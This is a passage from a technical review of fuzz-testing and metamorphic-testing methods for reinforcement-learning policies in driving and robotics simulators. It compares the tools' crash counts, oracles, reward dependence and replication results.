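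Suppose a CARLA start leads to a collision in 3 of 10 runs. The natural estimate of its failure probability is 0.3, but ten runs are few, and the 95% confidence interval goes from about 7% to 65%. Even if the true value is exactly 0.3, the verdict depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Result for a start with failure probability 0.3 |
|---|---|
| One run, as in MDPFuzz | Counts as a failure 30% of the time |
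| More than half of ten runs must fail | Counts as a failure about 5% of the time |
| At least one of ten runs must fail | Counts as a failure 97% of the time |
| Report the fraction of failed runs | Recorded as roughly 0.3 |

Biagiola and Tonella used the second rule for their humanoid and driving tasks, whose simulators are random. The rule gives stable results, but it would count a car as safe even if it crashed three times in ten from the same situation. Tappler and colleagues instead report the fraction of runs that fail, so readers can decide how much risk is too much.

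Randomness also complicates the question of fault, because even the best policy may sometimes crash. A reasonable measure is the excess over the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve:

$$\mathrm{excess}(s_0) = p_\pi(s_0) - \min_{\pi'} p_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

Suppose the tested policy fails from a given start with probability 0.3, and a second policy fails from the same start with probability 0.1. Then at least 0.2 of the tested policy's failure probability is avoidable. A single run of each policy can't show this. If both policies fail with probability 0.3, the tested one fails while the other succeeds in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of paired runs. Kang and colleagues' rule would count each of these as a fault, although the policies are equally good.

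The search signals also become less reliable, especially MDPFuzz's sensitivity, which is computed from only two runs. If two runs began from the example start with no alteration, one would end in a collision and the other would not 42% of the time. The fuzzer would therefore often measure a large change in reward and prioritize this seed, even though the change came from a car turning left instead of right.

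Repeating every test ten times solves most of these problems, but 2,400 CARLA episodes then cover only 240 starts. Testers can cover more by running each start once and repeating only the failures nine more times. With a failure rate of 7.2%, each start then takes about 1.65 episodes on average, which allows roughly 1,450 starts. But the first run would miss 70% of the starts that fail three times in ten.

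### Predicting failures before running them

Surrogate models save simulator time in a different way. A surrogate is a model that takes little compute to run and predicts whether an episode will fail, so the tester can screen many starts and simulate only those it predicts are most likely to fail. Biagiola and Tonella built their tool, Indago, around records from the agent's own training, each of which pairs an episode's configuration with its result.

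Indago first discards the earliest episodes, in which the agent was still acting almost at random, and trains a small neural network classifier to predict failure from the configuration. It then changes a configuration repeatedly to raise the predicted probability of failure, using the classifier's gradients to choose which number to change and in which direction. Indago applies this white-box technique to its own classifier, not to the policy.

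The experiment allowed each method 100 configurations per task. For Indago, the search took 5 seconds per configuration in the parking and humanoid tasks and 30 in the driving task. The average numbers of failures over ten repetitions were:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best predictions from a large random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, improving one configuration at a time | 13 | 3 | 11 |
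| Indago, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

These results came from rather poor classifiers. In the parking task, only 24% of the configurations that the classifier labelled as failures were failures, and it detected 17% of the actual failures. Such a classifier can still guide a search, because the search requires only a direction in which failures become more common.

The genetic search saves time only if the simulator is slow enough. In the parking task, it finds 27 times as many failures per simulation but adds 5 seconds to each simulation. Based on the figures in the table, it saves time there if testing a configuration takes more than about 0.2 seconds. The threshold is roughly 0.7 seconds for driving and 1.7 for the humanoid. BipedalWalker takes about 0.1 seconds per episode, which would be too fast for the search to save time.

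A simpler method, replaying configurations that had failed during training, produced 31 failures in the parking task, more than either version of Indago in the table. In the driving task it produced 13, compared with 42 for the genetic search. Replay can't find new failures, though, and many of the old ones are out of date because the agent kept learning. *DreamTest* re-ran 4,547 recorded parking configurations with the finished agent and found that 71 recorded failures, about 60% of those in the set, now passed, while 20 recorded passes failed.

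Newer surrogates improve on Indago. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) search for configurations that are likely to fail and unlike those already chosen. They found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in the driving task and 40% more in the parking task. DreamTest relies on its imagined episodes instead. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions found 29% more new failures in parking than the strongest competing method, 22% more in the humanoid task and 79% more in driving.

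All three tools need the training log, so they require data-box access. A tester without the log could build a substitute from random episodes, but at the walker's failure rate of 1.6%, collecting 200 failures would take about 12,500 episodes. In a slow simulator, running that many episodes would use up the time the surrogate was supposed to save.

### Do simulated failures recur on real hardware?

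A simulated crash carries over to a physical machine only if the simulator accurately models whatever caused it. The experiments on MDPFuzz, Indago and the Mario agents took place entirely in simulators, and Kang and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate these fuzzers in small or simulated environments. The crash counts in these studies therefore don't show what share of the failures would happen on hardware.

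Pang and colleagues argue that the crashes they found can occur in the real world, because the starting scenes are valid and look normal. This supports the realism of the starting scenes, but each crash also depends on what the simulator computes afterwards, such as tyre grip, braking delay and the camera image. Biagiola and Tonella point out that training with varied physics and learned models of motors is narrowing the gap between simulated and real robots. That is encouraging for transferring policies from simulation to real robots, but it doesn't measure how many of the failures found in simulation would also occur on real robots.

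Guided fuzzers may do worse than random testing here, because some, such as MDPFuzz, prioritize starting states where a tiny change alters the outcome. A crash that disappears when a car starts ten centimetres to the left may also disappear when the real road has slightly more grip than the simulated one. Real machines will also fail in ways that no simulator run shows, such as a motor overheating.

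Before using any hardware, a tester can re-run each crash in simulation with the friction, mass and sensor delay changed by a few per cent. Crashes that still occur under most of these changes are the best candidates for a physical test. Running 20 variations of each of 100 crashes takes 2,000 episodes, or about ten hours in CARLA.

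## Testing without the reward function

Testers can use the reward to guide the search or as the oracle that judges each episode. A bad reward does more harm as an oracle because it produces wrong findings, while as guidance it wastes test runs.

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz use reward only as guidance. Pang and colleagues and He and colleagues both do without the reward formula, but their fuzzers still need its value after every episode. Without those values, the methods described so far would fare very differently:

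| Method | What it uses reward for | What remains without reward values |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Choosing and keeping seeds | Novelty can still decide which seeds to keep, but the fuzzer can't compute sensitivity |
| CureFuzz | Choosing and keeping seeds | Novelty still guides both choices |
| MAP-Elites | Choosing between starts in the same cell | The grid still fills, but the search can't rank starts within a cell |
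| G-Model | Nothing | Everything |
| Delta | Guidance and oracle | Only the initial search for crashes |

Reward values are useful guidance in most of the tasks researchers have tried. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran a version of MDPFuzz that uses reward but no novelty measure. With the same number of tests, it found more failures than random testing in six of seven tasks. In the seventh, a lunar lander task where the agent failed from about 0.5% of starting states, the two methods found about the same number.

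### Who calculates the reward?

Pang and colleagues argue that their approach is realistic because rewards can be calculated from the observed states. A tester who doesn't have the reward formula needs someone else to do the calculation.

In the published experiments, the simulator computes the reward. If the simulator is open-source, testers can read the reward formula, so calling it unavailable means only that the fuzzer doesn't use it.

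A vendor could also calculate the reward and return one total per episode. This would give away more than it seems to. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), driving rewards are commonly a weighted sum of several factors, and the most common factors are collisions (for safety) and speed (for efficiency). Such a total has the form

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

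where the x's are quantities such as distance travelled and number of collisions, and the w's are the secret weights. A tester who guesses the right k quantities and can measure them needs only k sufficiently different episodes to solve for the weights. A vendor who wants to keep the formula secret therefore has a reason to withhold the values as well.

The recorded states may also contain too little information. Pang and colleagues give the example of a tester who collects a driving policy's camera frames and the matching reward. A forward-facing camera doesn't show a car that hits from behind, and it may not show the speed limit, although the simulator has this information.

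If nobody supplies a reward, testers can write their own, as the client does in CORE-RL, where client and vendor have different objectives. Pang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a search can use a reward that played no part in training. Two of their five policies, the ACAS Xu networks and a CARLA driver trained by imitating an expert, learned without a reward. MDPFuzz still used a cumulative reward to test them (an average of 30.73 over 3,000 ordinary ACAS Xu episodes), and it found crashes in both. But the reward has to fall as the policy gets closer to a crash.

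### A fast driver that scores well until it crashes

Suppose a driving policy earns 1 point per metre and loses 50 points for a collision. Each episode lasts 20 seconds unless a collision ends it sooner. The table shows invented numbers for five starts. A′ is a slight mutation of A, and B′ and C are slight mutations of B. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car approaches it, and the last column gives its lowest value during the episode.

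| Start | What happens | Reward | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The car crawls 100 m in dense traffic | 100 | 3.0 s |
| A′ | Traffic is denser and the car covers 90 m | 90 | 3.2 s |
| B | The car covers 300 m and swerves around a stopped lorry | 300 | 0.8 s |
| B′ | The car swerves later, brakes less and covers 302 m | 302 | 0.6 s |
| C | The car hits the lorry after 270 m | 220 | 0 s |

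The crash earns more than twice as much reward as the safe crawl. MDPFuzz keeps A′ because it earned less than A, and discards B′, which earned more than B, unless the state sequence is unfamiliar. Further mutations of A lead to thicker traffic and lower rewards until the car can barely move and is unlikely to hit anything. By then, the fuzzer has discarded the safe start that came closest to a crash.

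The choice of seeds has the same bias. Suppose the nudges that measure sensitivity have length 1 and turn A into A′ and B into B′. The sensitivities are then 10 and 2, and if A and B are the only seeds in the pool, the fuzzer picks A 83% of the time. By chance, the nudge could instead turn B into C, which would raise B's sensitivity to 80 and make the fuzzer pick B 89% of the time. The fuzzer would also record C as a crash if it reached C directly, whatever the reward.

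A larger collision penalty would not solve the problem. MDPFuzz compares a mutant's reward with its parent's only if the mutant did not crash, and the parent almost never crashed either. The penalty therefore hardly ever affects the comparison, whether it is 50 points or 1,000. Pang and colleagues say that testers can define other kinds of failure as long as these produce reasonably low rewards. That condition is too weak, because near misses must also earn less than comfortable runs. The walker probably comes closer to meeting this stronger condition, since it loses forward progress when it stumbles.

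If the score is the shortest time to collision, the fuzzer reverses both decisions, keeping B′ and discarding A′. A tester's own score can therefore guide the search better than the reward used to train the policy. To calculate time to collision, the tester needs the positions and speeds of the other vehicles, which a simulator provides but a vendor interface might not.

Reward functions for real autonomous driving also have serious flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and found near-universal flaws when they applied them to published work in the field.

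### Crash rules

The simplest oracle that needs no reward is a crash rule written for the task. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's taxi game, for instance, the policy fails if it hits something or tries to drop off a passenger when the taxi is empty. Such rules take little work to write, and a reader can see what each failure means, but they don't detect a policy that is merely slow or wasteful.

Some crash rules are reward thresholds. He and colleagues tested Delta on tasks including Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses 1 point per step. They counted an episode as a safety failure if the reward fell below −100. This is effectively a limit of about 100 steps, which a tester can count without seeing the reward. It is also a strange definition of a safety failure, since the agent's average reward was −81.3 and taking longer does no harm. The CureFuzz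 paper's definition of a crash would exclude it. The Acrobot rule produced an average of 1,184 failures per run, compared with 77 to 252 in the other four tasks.

### Comparing a start with an easier one

Metamorphic testing is for cases where the tester doesn't know the right answer but does know how two answers should relate. An addition program, for example, should give the same result for a + b and b + a. *Gimitest* defines a metamorphic relation for a program P as

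$$r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y)),$$

where r_i relates two inputs x and y, and r_o relates the corresponding outputs. If the inputs satisfy r_i and the outputs violate r_o, the program has a bug.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, test policies by comparing how they handle a situation and an easier version of it. A policy that gets through heavy traffic should also get through the same traffic with one car removed. If it crashes only in the easier version, the crash was avoidable.

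The argument also works when outcomes are random. Write p_π(s) for the tested policy's failure probability from state s, as before, and p*(s) for the lowest that any policy could achieve. If t is easier than s, then p*(t) ≤ p*(s). If the tested policy nevertheless fails more often from t than from s, then

$$p^*(t) \leq p^*(s) \leq p_\pi(s) < p_\pi(t).$$

Some policy must therefore do better than π from t, and the tester doesn't have to find it. This is a big advantage over Kang and colleagues' method, which needs an independently trained policy to show that a crash was avoidable. Here the evidence is that the tested policy succeeded at something harder.

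#### How well it works

Eniser and colleagues tested the idea in three games with a tool called π-fuzz. In Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road where the other cars keep constant speeds. The tool collects a varied set of mid-game states by taking random actions. For each state, it estimates the policy's failure probability from 50 runs. It then creates up to 500 harder versions of the state by adding a car at a safe distance and runs the policy 50 times from each. If the policy fails less often from any harder version, the original state counts as a bug.

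Over eight 24-hour runs, the metamorphic oracle found an average of 553.2 bugs in Highway without using the reward. That is 94% of the 588.7 found by a perfect oracle, which was feasible only because the game is so simple.

Some of the 553 could be false alarms, because the oracle compares one noisy estimate with as many as 500 others. If the policy's true failure rate is 30% from a state and from all 500 harder versions of it, the lowest of the 500 estimates will typically be around 12%, and the oracle will report a bug without evidence of one. A second version of the oracle avoids this by fixing the simulator's random seed and running each state once. It found 71.2 of the 79.8 failures that were avoidable under the chosen seeds, or 89%.

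In a lunar-landing game, Eniser and colleagues found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that counted every crash as a bug would have been wrong about at least half of them. The share is probably lower for ordinary starts, because random actions before the policy takes over can put the lander in a position where a crash is unavoidable.

#### What it needs

The oracle needs a simulator that the tester can set to any state and a reliable way to make a situation easier or harder. Eniser and colleagues wrote these changes by hand, raising or lowering the ground under the lander and making the walker's terrain rougher or smoother. The oracle uses only the policy's actions, but π-fuzz also reads action probabilities from the network to generate some of its test states.

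A change meant to make a task easier can make it harder. Removing a car makes the task easier in Highway because the other cars don't react. In CARLA they do, so removing a slow lorry could let a faster car through and cause an unavoidable collision. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2023) derives the relations automatically from the structure of the task, but only for classical planning, where the tester has a formal model that CARLA lacks.

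The changes also have to be small, because the policy will fail on a version that is much harder. If it fails on every harder version tested, the oracle misses the bug. Finding a harder version that the policy can handle also takes many episodes. With a fixed seed, one failing state can take up to 500 extra runs, or two and a half hours at CARLA's 18 seconds per episode.

Metamorphic relations can also reveal problems in episodes that succeed. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies five such relations to robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action, and finds that the relations complement ordinary success rules because they assess how the robot carries out a task as well as whether it finishes.

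### Delta: a challenger trained on the agent's own record

Delta uses reward as the oracle, to find episodes in which the agent could have done better. Nobody knows the highest possible reward from most starts, so Delta trains a second agent, the challenger, and compares the two:

1. Run CureFuzz on the agent for two hours and record every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. Train the challenger on this record with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without running the environment.
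3. Fuzz for another two hours, running both agents from each start. Report an issue if

$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{agent}} + \delta,$$

where R is the cumulative reward and δ is a margin that the tester chooses. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments. The search in step 3 favours starts where the challenger wins by a lot, where the agent visits unfamiliar states, or where the two agents behave differently.

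They tested Delta in five environments: CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, and two simulated robots called Hopper (one leg) and Walker2D (two legs). The baselines were MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and G-Model, all with the same challenger as the oracle and the same two hours. The figures below are averages, with five runs for each count of issues:

| Environment | Agent's reward | Challenger's reward | Issues, Delta | Issues, best baseline | Gain |
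|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 | 72.0 | 46.7% |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 | 1,959.2 | 91.5% |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 | 3,869.0 | 40.9% |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 | 1,261.2 | 37.9% |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 | 1,150.4 | 34.1% |

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per environment, and its average gain over the best baseline was 50.2%.

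#### What the issues are worth

Each issue shows that the agent could have done better, though perhaps only slightly. The environments are deterministic, so if the challenger earns more than the agent from the same start, a better sequence of actions exists. MountainCar and Acrobot account for 73% of all the issues, and in both tasks the agent loses 1 point per step. With δ at zero, it counts as an issue if the challenger reaches the goal just one step sooner than the agent.

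The Acrobot challenger is slightly worse than the agent on average but wins from 5,450 starts. Any two policies of similar quality that act differently will each win from some starts, so the number of wins partly measures how different the policies are. Many issues are also near-duplicates. When He and colleagues grouped the agent's episodes by similarity, the thousands of MountainCar issues fell into only three or four patterns of behaviour. Walker2D had between 445 and 1,506 patterns, depending on how strictly they defined similarity.

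Delta's 50.2% gain comes largely from guiding its search with the same criterion the oracle uses. The baselines search for crashes or novelty, while Delta also searches for starts where the challenger earns more. Without this guidance, Delta found 2,238 issues in Acrobot, fewer than MDPFuzz.

In a version of Hopper with random wind, He and colleagues ran each agent five times per start and required a statistically significant difference to count an issue. Delta found 87.8 issues, compared with 32.4 for the best baseline. This is far fewer than Delta found in ordinary Hopper, partly because each start takes ten episodes instead of two. The significance test probably also removed many trivial differences, but at the 5% level they used, it can still flag up to about one in 20 starts where the agents are equally good.

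#### What Delta needs from the reward

Delta needs more reward data than MDPFuzz or CureFuzz because its default training algorithm, BCQ, learns from the reward at every step. An interface that returns only episode totals isn't enough for BCQ. He et al. also tried behavioural cloning, which trains the challenger to copy the agent's recorded actions without using rewards. Episode totals would then be enough to compare the two agents. Cloned challengers found an average of 1,341 issues per environment, 53% as many as BCQ. The difference is a rough estimate of how many issues a tester would miss with only episode totals.

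The reward also has to reflect the tester's goals. He et al. use the reward the agent trained on, and suggest that testers can add new concerns to it and run Delta again. An issue found with a modified reward is useful because it shows that the agent falls short of the tester's goals, but it doesn't show that training went wrong.

A badly designed reward can make Delta's findings harmful. In start A of the driving example, the agent crawls safely through traffic and earns 100 points. A reckless challenger might cover 200 metres before crashing and earn 150. Delta would then report the careful driver as faulty. A tester can prevent this by rejecting any comparison in which the challenger crashes, but that again requires a crash rule.

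He and colleagues suggest that if a challenger fails to win, this confirms that the agent is close to optimal. This is weak evidence, because the challenger learned only from the agent's own episodes. If the agent never took a faster route, those episodes contain no complete example of one, and the challenger may not find one either.

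## What fuzzing finds for a given test budget

The number of crashes a fuzzer finds depends on how many tests it completes and how many of them end in a crash:

$$C = \frac{B}{t}\,q,$$

where B is the time budget, t is the average time per test with all overhead included, and q is the share of tests that crash. Guidance should raise q, but it also raises t. A study that gives every method the same number of hours compares C, and a study that gives every method the same number of tests compares q. The two can rank the same fuzzers differently, and this accounts for much of the disagreement in the published results.

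### The original results

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for twelve hours on each of five policies and repeated every run three times. The averages were:

| Policy | Mutants tested | Crashes | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 161.7 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88.0 | 2.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 135.7 | 0.08% |
| Three-agent navigation | 531,200 | 80.7 | 0.02% |
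| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124.0 | 1.9% |

The only comparison was between MDPFuzz and a version without the novelty measure, which found clearly fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the novelty measure added 37 crashes over the last eight hours.

The paper has no random-testing baseline. The nearest substitute is the two hours of random sampling that supplied the seeds, which produced one crash for the reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA. If the sampling ran at the pace of the later fuzzing, it covered roughly 300 to 600 episodes, so perhaps 0.2% to 0.3% of random starts crashed, compared with 4.7% of the mutants. One crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the guidance helped with this driver.

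He and colleagues then tested CureFuzz on the same five policies, with MDPFuzz and G-Model as baselines. Each method had twelve hours, and the figures are averages over five runs. The last column shows CureFuzz without its novelty score.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
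| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Three-agent navigation | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

(The paper's text once gives 195 instead of 295 for the first CureFuzz figure. The 86.7% improvement over G-Model that it reports in the same sentence fits only 295.)

CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on every policy, by 46% to 422%. He et al. also checked whether the crashes differed from one another by dividing each input dimension into intervals and counting the grid cells that contained a crash. With 100 intervals per dimension, CureFuzz's crashes for the first CARLA driver occupied 89 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 30. With five intervals, they occupied 10 and 9, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how fine the grid is.

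This paper also lacks a random baseline, which matters for the walker. Kang and colleagues later ran random testing for twelve hours on a walker policy trained with the same algorithm and found 8,026 crashes, about twelve times CureFuzz's 658. The computers differed, and the simulator probably ran at different speeds too, since Pang and colleagues' walker needed about 6.5 seconds per mutant while Kang and colleagues' random tests took 0.1 seconds each. Speeding up the simulator would have helped a tester far more than switching fuzzers.

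### Does MDPFuzz's novelty measure help?

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues set out to replicate Pang and colleagues' comparison, starting with the original code. Besides the reset bugs in the three-agent game, they found that about 20% of the walker's mutations left the terrain unchanged, so the fuzzer was repeating earlier tests. The code's parameter values also differed from those used in the experiments, which Pang and colleagues attributed to later debugging.

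The most important problem was in the reduced version, which the code included only for the walker. This version still calculated the novelty of every episode and then ignored the result. When the budget is measured in hours, these unused calculations take time away from testing. When the replicators asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested building them in the same way. The replicators suspect that the reduced versions in the original comparison were also built this way.

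When they removed the calculation entirely, the reduced version found more failures than the full one in three of the four environments, all except CARLA. In the three-agent game, the full version found more failures only while the bugs were still in the code, which suggests that the bugs were present during the original evaluation. Correcting the walker's mutations did not change the result.

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues then wrote a new implementation from the published algorithm and tested it on seven tasks: the original four environments, a pole-balancing task, a lunar lander and a taxi game. They gave every method 5,000 tests, including those used to collect seeds. They ran each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

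When both versions run the same number of tests, the reduced version's speed gives it no advantage. It still found at least as many failures as the full version in all seven tasks, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. The replicators also tried 20 combinations of settings for the density model and found none that justified using it. The novelty measure therefore takes time without improving the search, at least for finding failures.

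This is strong evidence against MDPFuzz's way of measuring novelty, but it doesn't settle whether novelty helps in general. CureFuzz found between 1.8 and 6.4 times as many crashes with its own novelty score as without it. That result comes only from He and colleagues' experiments, because the replication did not cover CureFuzz.

The lunar lander was the only task in which neither version of MDPFuzz beat random testing. At its failure rate of about 0.5%, 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. To see why guidance had not helped, the replicators ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starting points. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, including one corner of the input space, which should have favored a guided search. One possible explanation is that the reward hardly falls until a starting point is already inside a failing region, so it would not guide the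 fuzzer toward one.

### Twelve hours on the same hardware

In their twelve-hour comparison of five fuzzers with random testing, Kang and colleagues counted only unique crashes that passed their check with a second policy. The averages over five runs for random testing and MDPFuzz were:

| Environment | Method | Tests | Unique crashes | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 0.91% |
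| MountainCar | MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 1.31% |
| BipedalWalker | Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% |
| BipedalWalker | MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% |
| CARLA | Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.61% |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.19% |

The formula at the start of this section separates the two effects. On MountainCar, MDPFuzz's tests were 1.44 times as likely to crash, but it ran only 0.71 times as many, for a gain of about 2%. The factors were 1.83 and 0.81 on the walker, for a gain of 49%, and 2.30 and 0.80 in CARLA, for a gain of 85%.

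The MountainCar gain of 130 crashes could easily be chance, because random testing's own total had a standard deviation of about 155 across runs. The CARLA gain is much larger but also uncertain. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes there with a standard deviation of about 160, while random testing's standard deviation was only about 7. Someone with time for a single run in CARLA should expect more crashes from MDPFuzz on average, but that run might find no more than random testing would.

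The other four fuzzers mostly did worse. The table gives unique crashes, with the share of tests that crashed in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

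Random testing found more crashes than all four other methods on MountainCar and the walker, and more than two of them in CARLA. Quality-diversity search had the highest crash share of any method on the walker, with 5.56% of its tests ending in a crash, but it found fewer crashes than random testing because it ran fewer than a third as many tests. At that rate, it would have found the most crashes if every method had run the same number of tests. A high crash share would be useful in a slow simulator, but in CARLA the share for quality-diversity search was well below MDPFuzz's.

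A tester with less than twelve hours needs to know how early a method finds crashes, which Kang and colleagues measure by the area under the curve of crashes found against time. With time in hours, a method that finds crashes at a steady pace for twelve hours has an area of six times its final total. Random testing on the walker fits this almost exactly, with an area of 48,439 against a predicted 48,156. Quality-diversity search had an area of 54,275, although six times its total is only 43,980, so it must have found many of its crashes early and been ahead of random testing for part of the run.

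The areas for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz are not comparable with the others because both fuzzers ran out of seeds on the walker within eight hours, and the calculation apparently stops when the fuzzer does. If it continued to the twelfth hour, CureFuzz's 1,000 crashes would add 4,000 to its area after the eighth hour, but the paper reports a total area of only 1,474.

### Different programs under one name

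These results seem to contradict each other. On the walker, Kang and colleagues found that MDPFuzz produced twelve times as many crashes as CureFuzz, while He and colleagues found that CureFuzz produced five times as many as MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz also came first in a study that cites the replication's criticism of it. Most of the conflict disappears once the versions of MDPFuzz are separated:

| Study | Version of MDPFuzz |
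|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | The original, with novelty guidance |
| He and colleagues | The original authors' released code |
| Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues | The original and a new implementation, each with and without novelty guidance |
| Kang and colleagues | An "updated version", almost certainly without novelty guidance |

Kang and colleagues don't say whether they switched off the novelty guidance, but their test counts suggest they did. On the walker, MDPFuzz took 24% longer per test than random testing, which is about what the extra episodes for measuring sensitivity would add. In the replication, by contrast, the density calculation used for novelty guidance more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA.

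If that is right, Kang and colleagues' study supports the replication's finding that a simple search using reward and sensitivity does well. The study doesn't refute the CureFuzz paper's result on the walker, because He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with the slow version. The study's CureFuzz total is also hard to interpret, since the program ran out of seeds early.

The results on CARLA still conflict. Overhead is a small part of the running time there, and CureFuzz completed 2,217 tests, more than MDPFuzz did. It still found fewer crashes than random testing in Kang and colleagues' study, although in its own paper it had found more than twice as many as MDPFuzz. The two studies used different driving policies, test inputs and definitions of a crash, any of which could explain the conflict. CureFuzz's total also varied by about 42% between runs.

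### Many crashes, few kinds

Kang and colleagues sorted each method's crashes into clusters in two ways: by their starting configurations (input diversity) and by what happened in the episode (output diversity). On MountainCar, every method averaged between 2.0 and 2.8 clusters on both measures. The other environments gave these averages:

| Method | Walker, input | Walker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
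|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

(The paper's text describes SeqDivFuzz's 8.0 on the walker as output diversity, but its table lists the figure under input diversity.)

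Two is probably the lowest value the method can return, because it chooses the number of clusters with a score that compares each crash's own cluster with the nearest other one. A value of 2.0 may therefore mean that the crashes had no clear grouping.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two clusters of behaviour. Random testing found about half as many crashes in six clusters, and a developer looking for different faults might well learn more from the smaller set. When Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues plotted the failures from CARLA and the three-agent game in two dimensions, random testing's failures were widely spread, while the fuzzers' were concentrated in a few groups. One would expect this concentration from a search that keeps mutating the seeds closest to failure.

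However, the cluster counts vary widely between runs. SeqDivFuzz's count of 8.0 has a standard deviation of about 6, and CureFuzz's 7.4 has one of about 5. With five runs each, the order of the methods in the middle of the table could easily change.

Kang and colleagues also report that different fuzzers almost never found crashes from the same starts, and they recommend combining several fuzzers. The advice is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak support for it if they compared exact starts. The CARLA input has 66 numbers, most of them continuous, so two runs of random testing would hardly share any starts either. The cluster counts support the advice better, because no method found both the most crashes and the greatest variety of crashes.

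### Why a crash share is not a failure rate

A policy's failure rate is the probability that an episode fails when the start comes from a stated distribution D:

$$p = \Pr_{s_0 \sim D}\big[\mathrm{crash}(\pi, s_0)\big].$$

D might be a uniform distribution over all valid terrains, or the distribution of traffic that a car meets on a particular route. A fuzzer draws its tests from a different distribution, which shifts towards tests that are more likely to cause failures as the search goes on.

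In the walker experiments, the share of tests that crashed ranged from 1.04% with G-Model to 5.56% with quality-diversity search, although every method tested the same policy. Only random testing's 1.81% estimates a failure rate, and only for terrains drawn the way Kang and colleagues drew them. It roughly agrees with their separate estimate of 1.6% from 1,000 random terrains.

Crash totals are no better for comparing policies with each other. In the experiments on Delta, He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for two hours on each of five agents and also measured how often each agent succeeded in 100 ordinary episodes:

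| Agent | Crashes found in two hours | Success in ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 97% |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 97% |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 99% |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 95% |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 93% |

The fuzzer found more than twice as many crashes in MountainCar as in CartPole, although the MountainCar agent failed in one of 100 ordinary episodes and the CartPole agent failed in three. Those samples are too small to show which agent fails more often, as the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates overlap (94.6% to 99.8% for MountainCar and 91.6% to 99.0% for CartPole). The crash totals don't show this either, because they also depend on how many episodes fit into two hours and on how easily the fuzzer can turn one failure into many.

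A tester also cannot put an ordinary confidence interval around a fuzzer's crash share, because the standard formulas assume independent tests and a fuzzer chooses each test based on earlier ones. In principle, the tester could correct for this by weighting each test according to how much more often the fuzzer picks that start than D would. But a fuzzer that works by repeated mutation doesn't calculate those probabilities, so the correction is rarely practical.

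### How many random episodes are enough?

Random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate even if it finds no failures. If the policy fails with probability p, then n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident that the failure rate is below some limit p, the tester needs enough episodes that an unbroken run of successes would be unlikely if the rate were p or higher:

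$$(1-p)^n \leq \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

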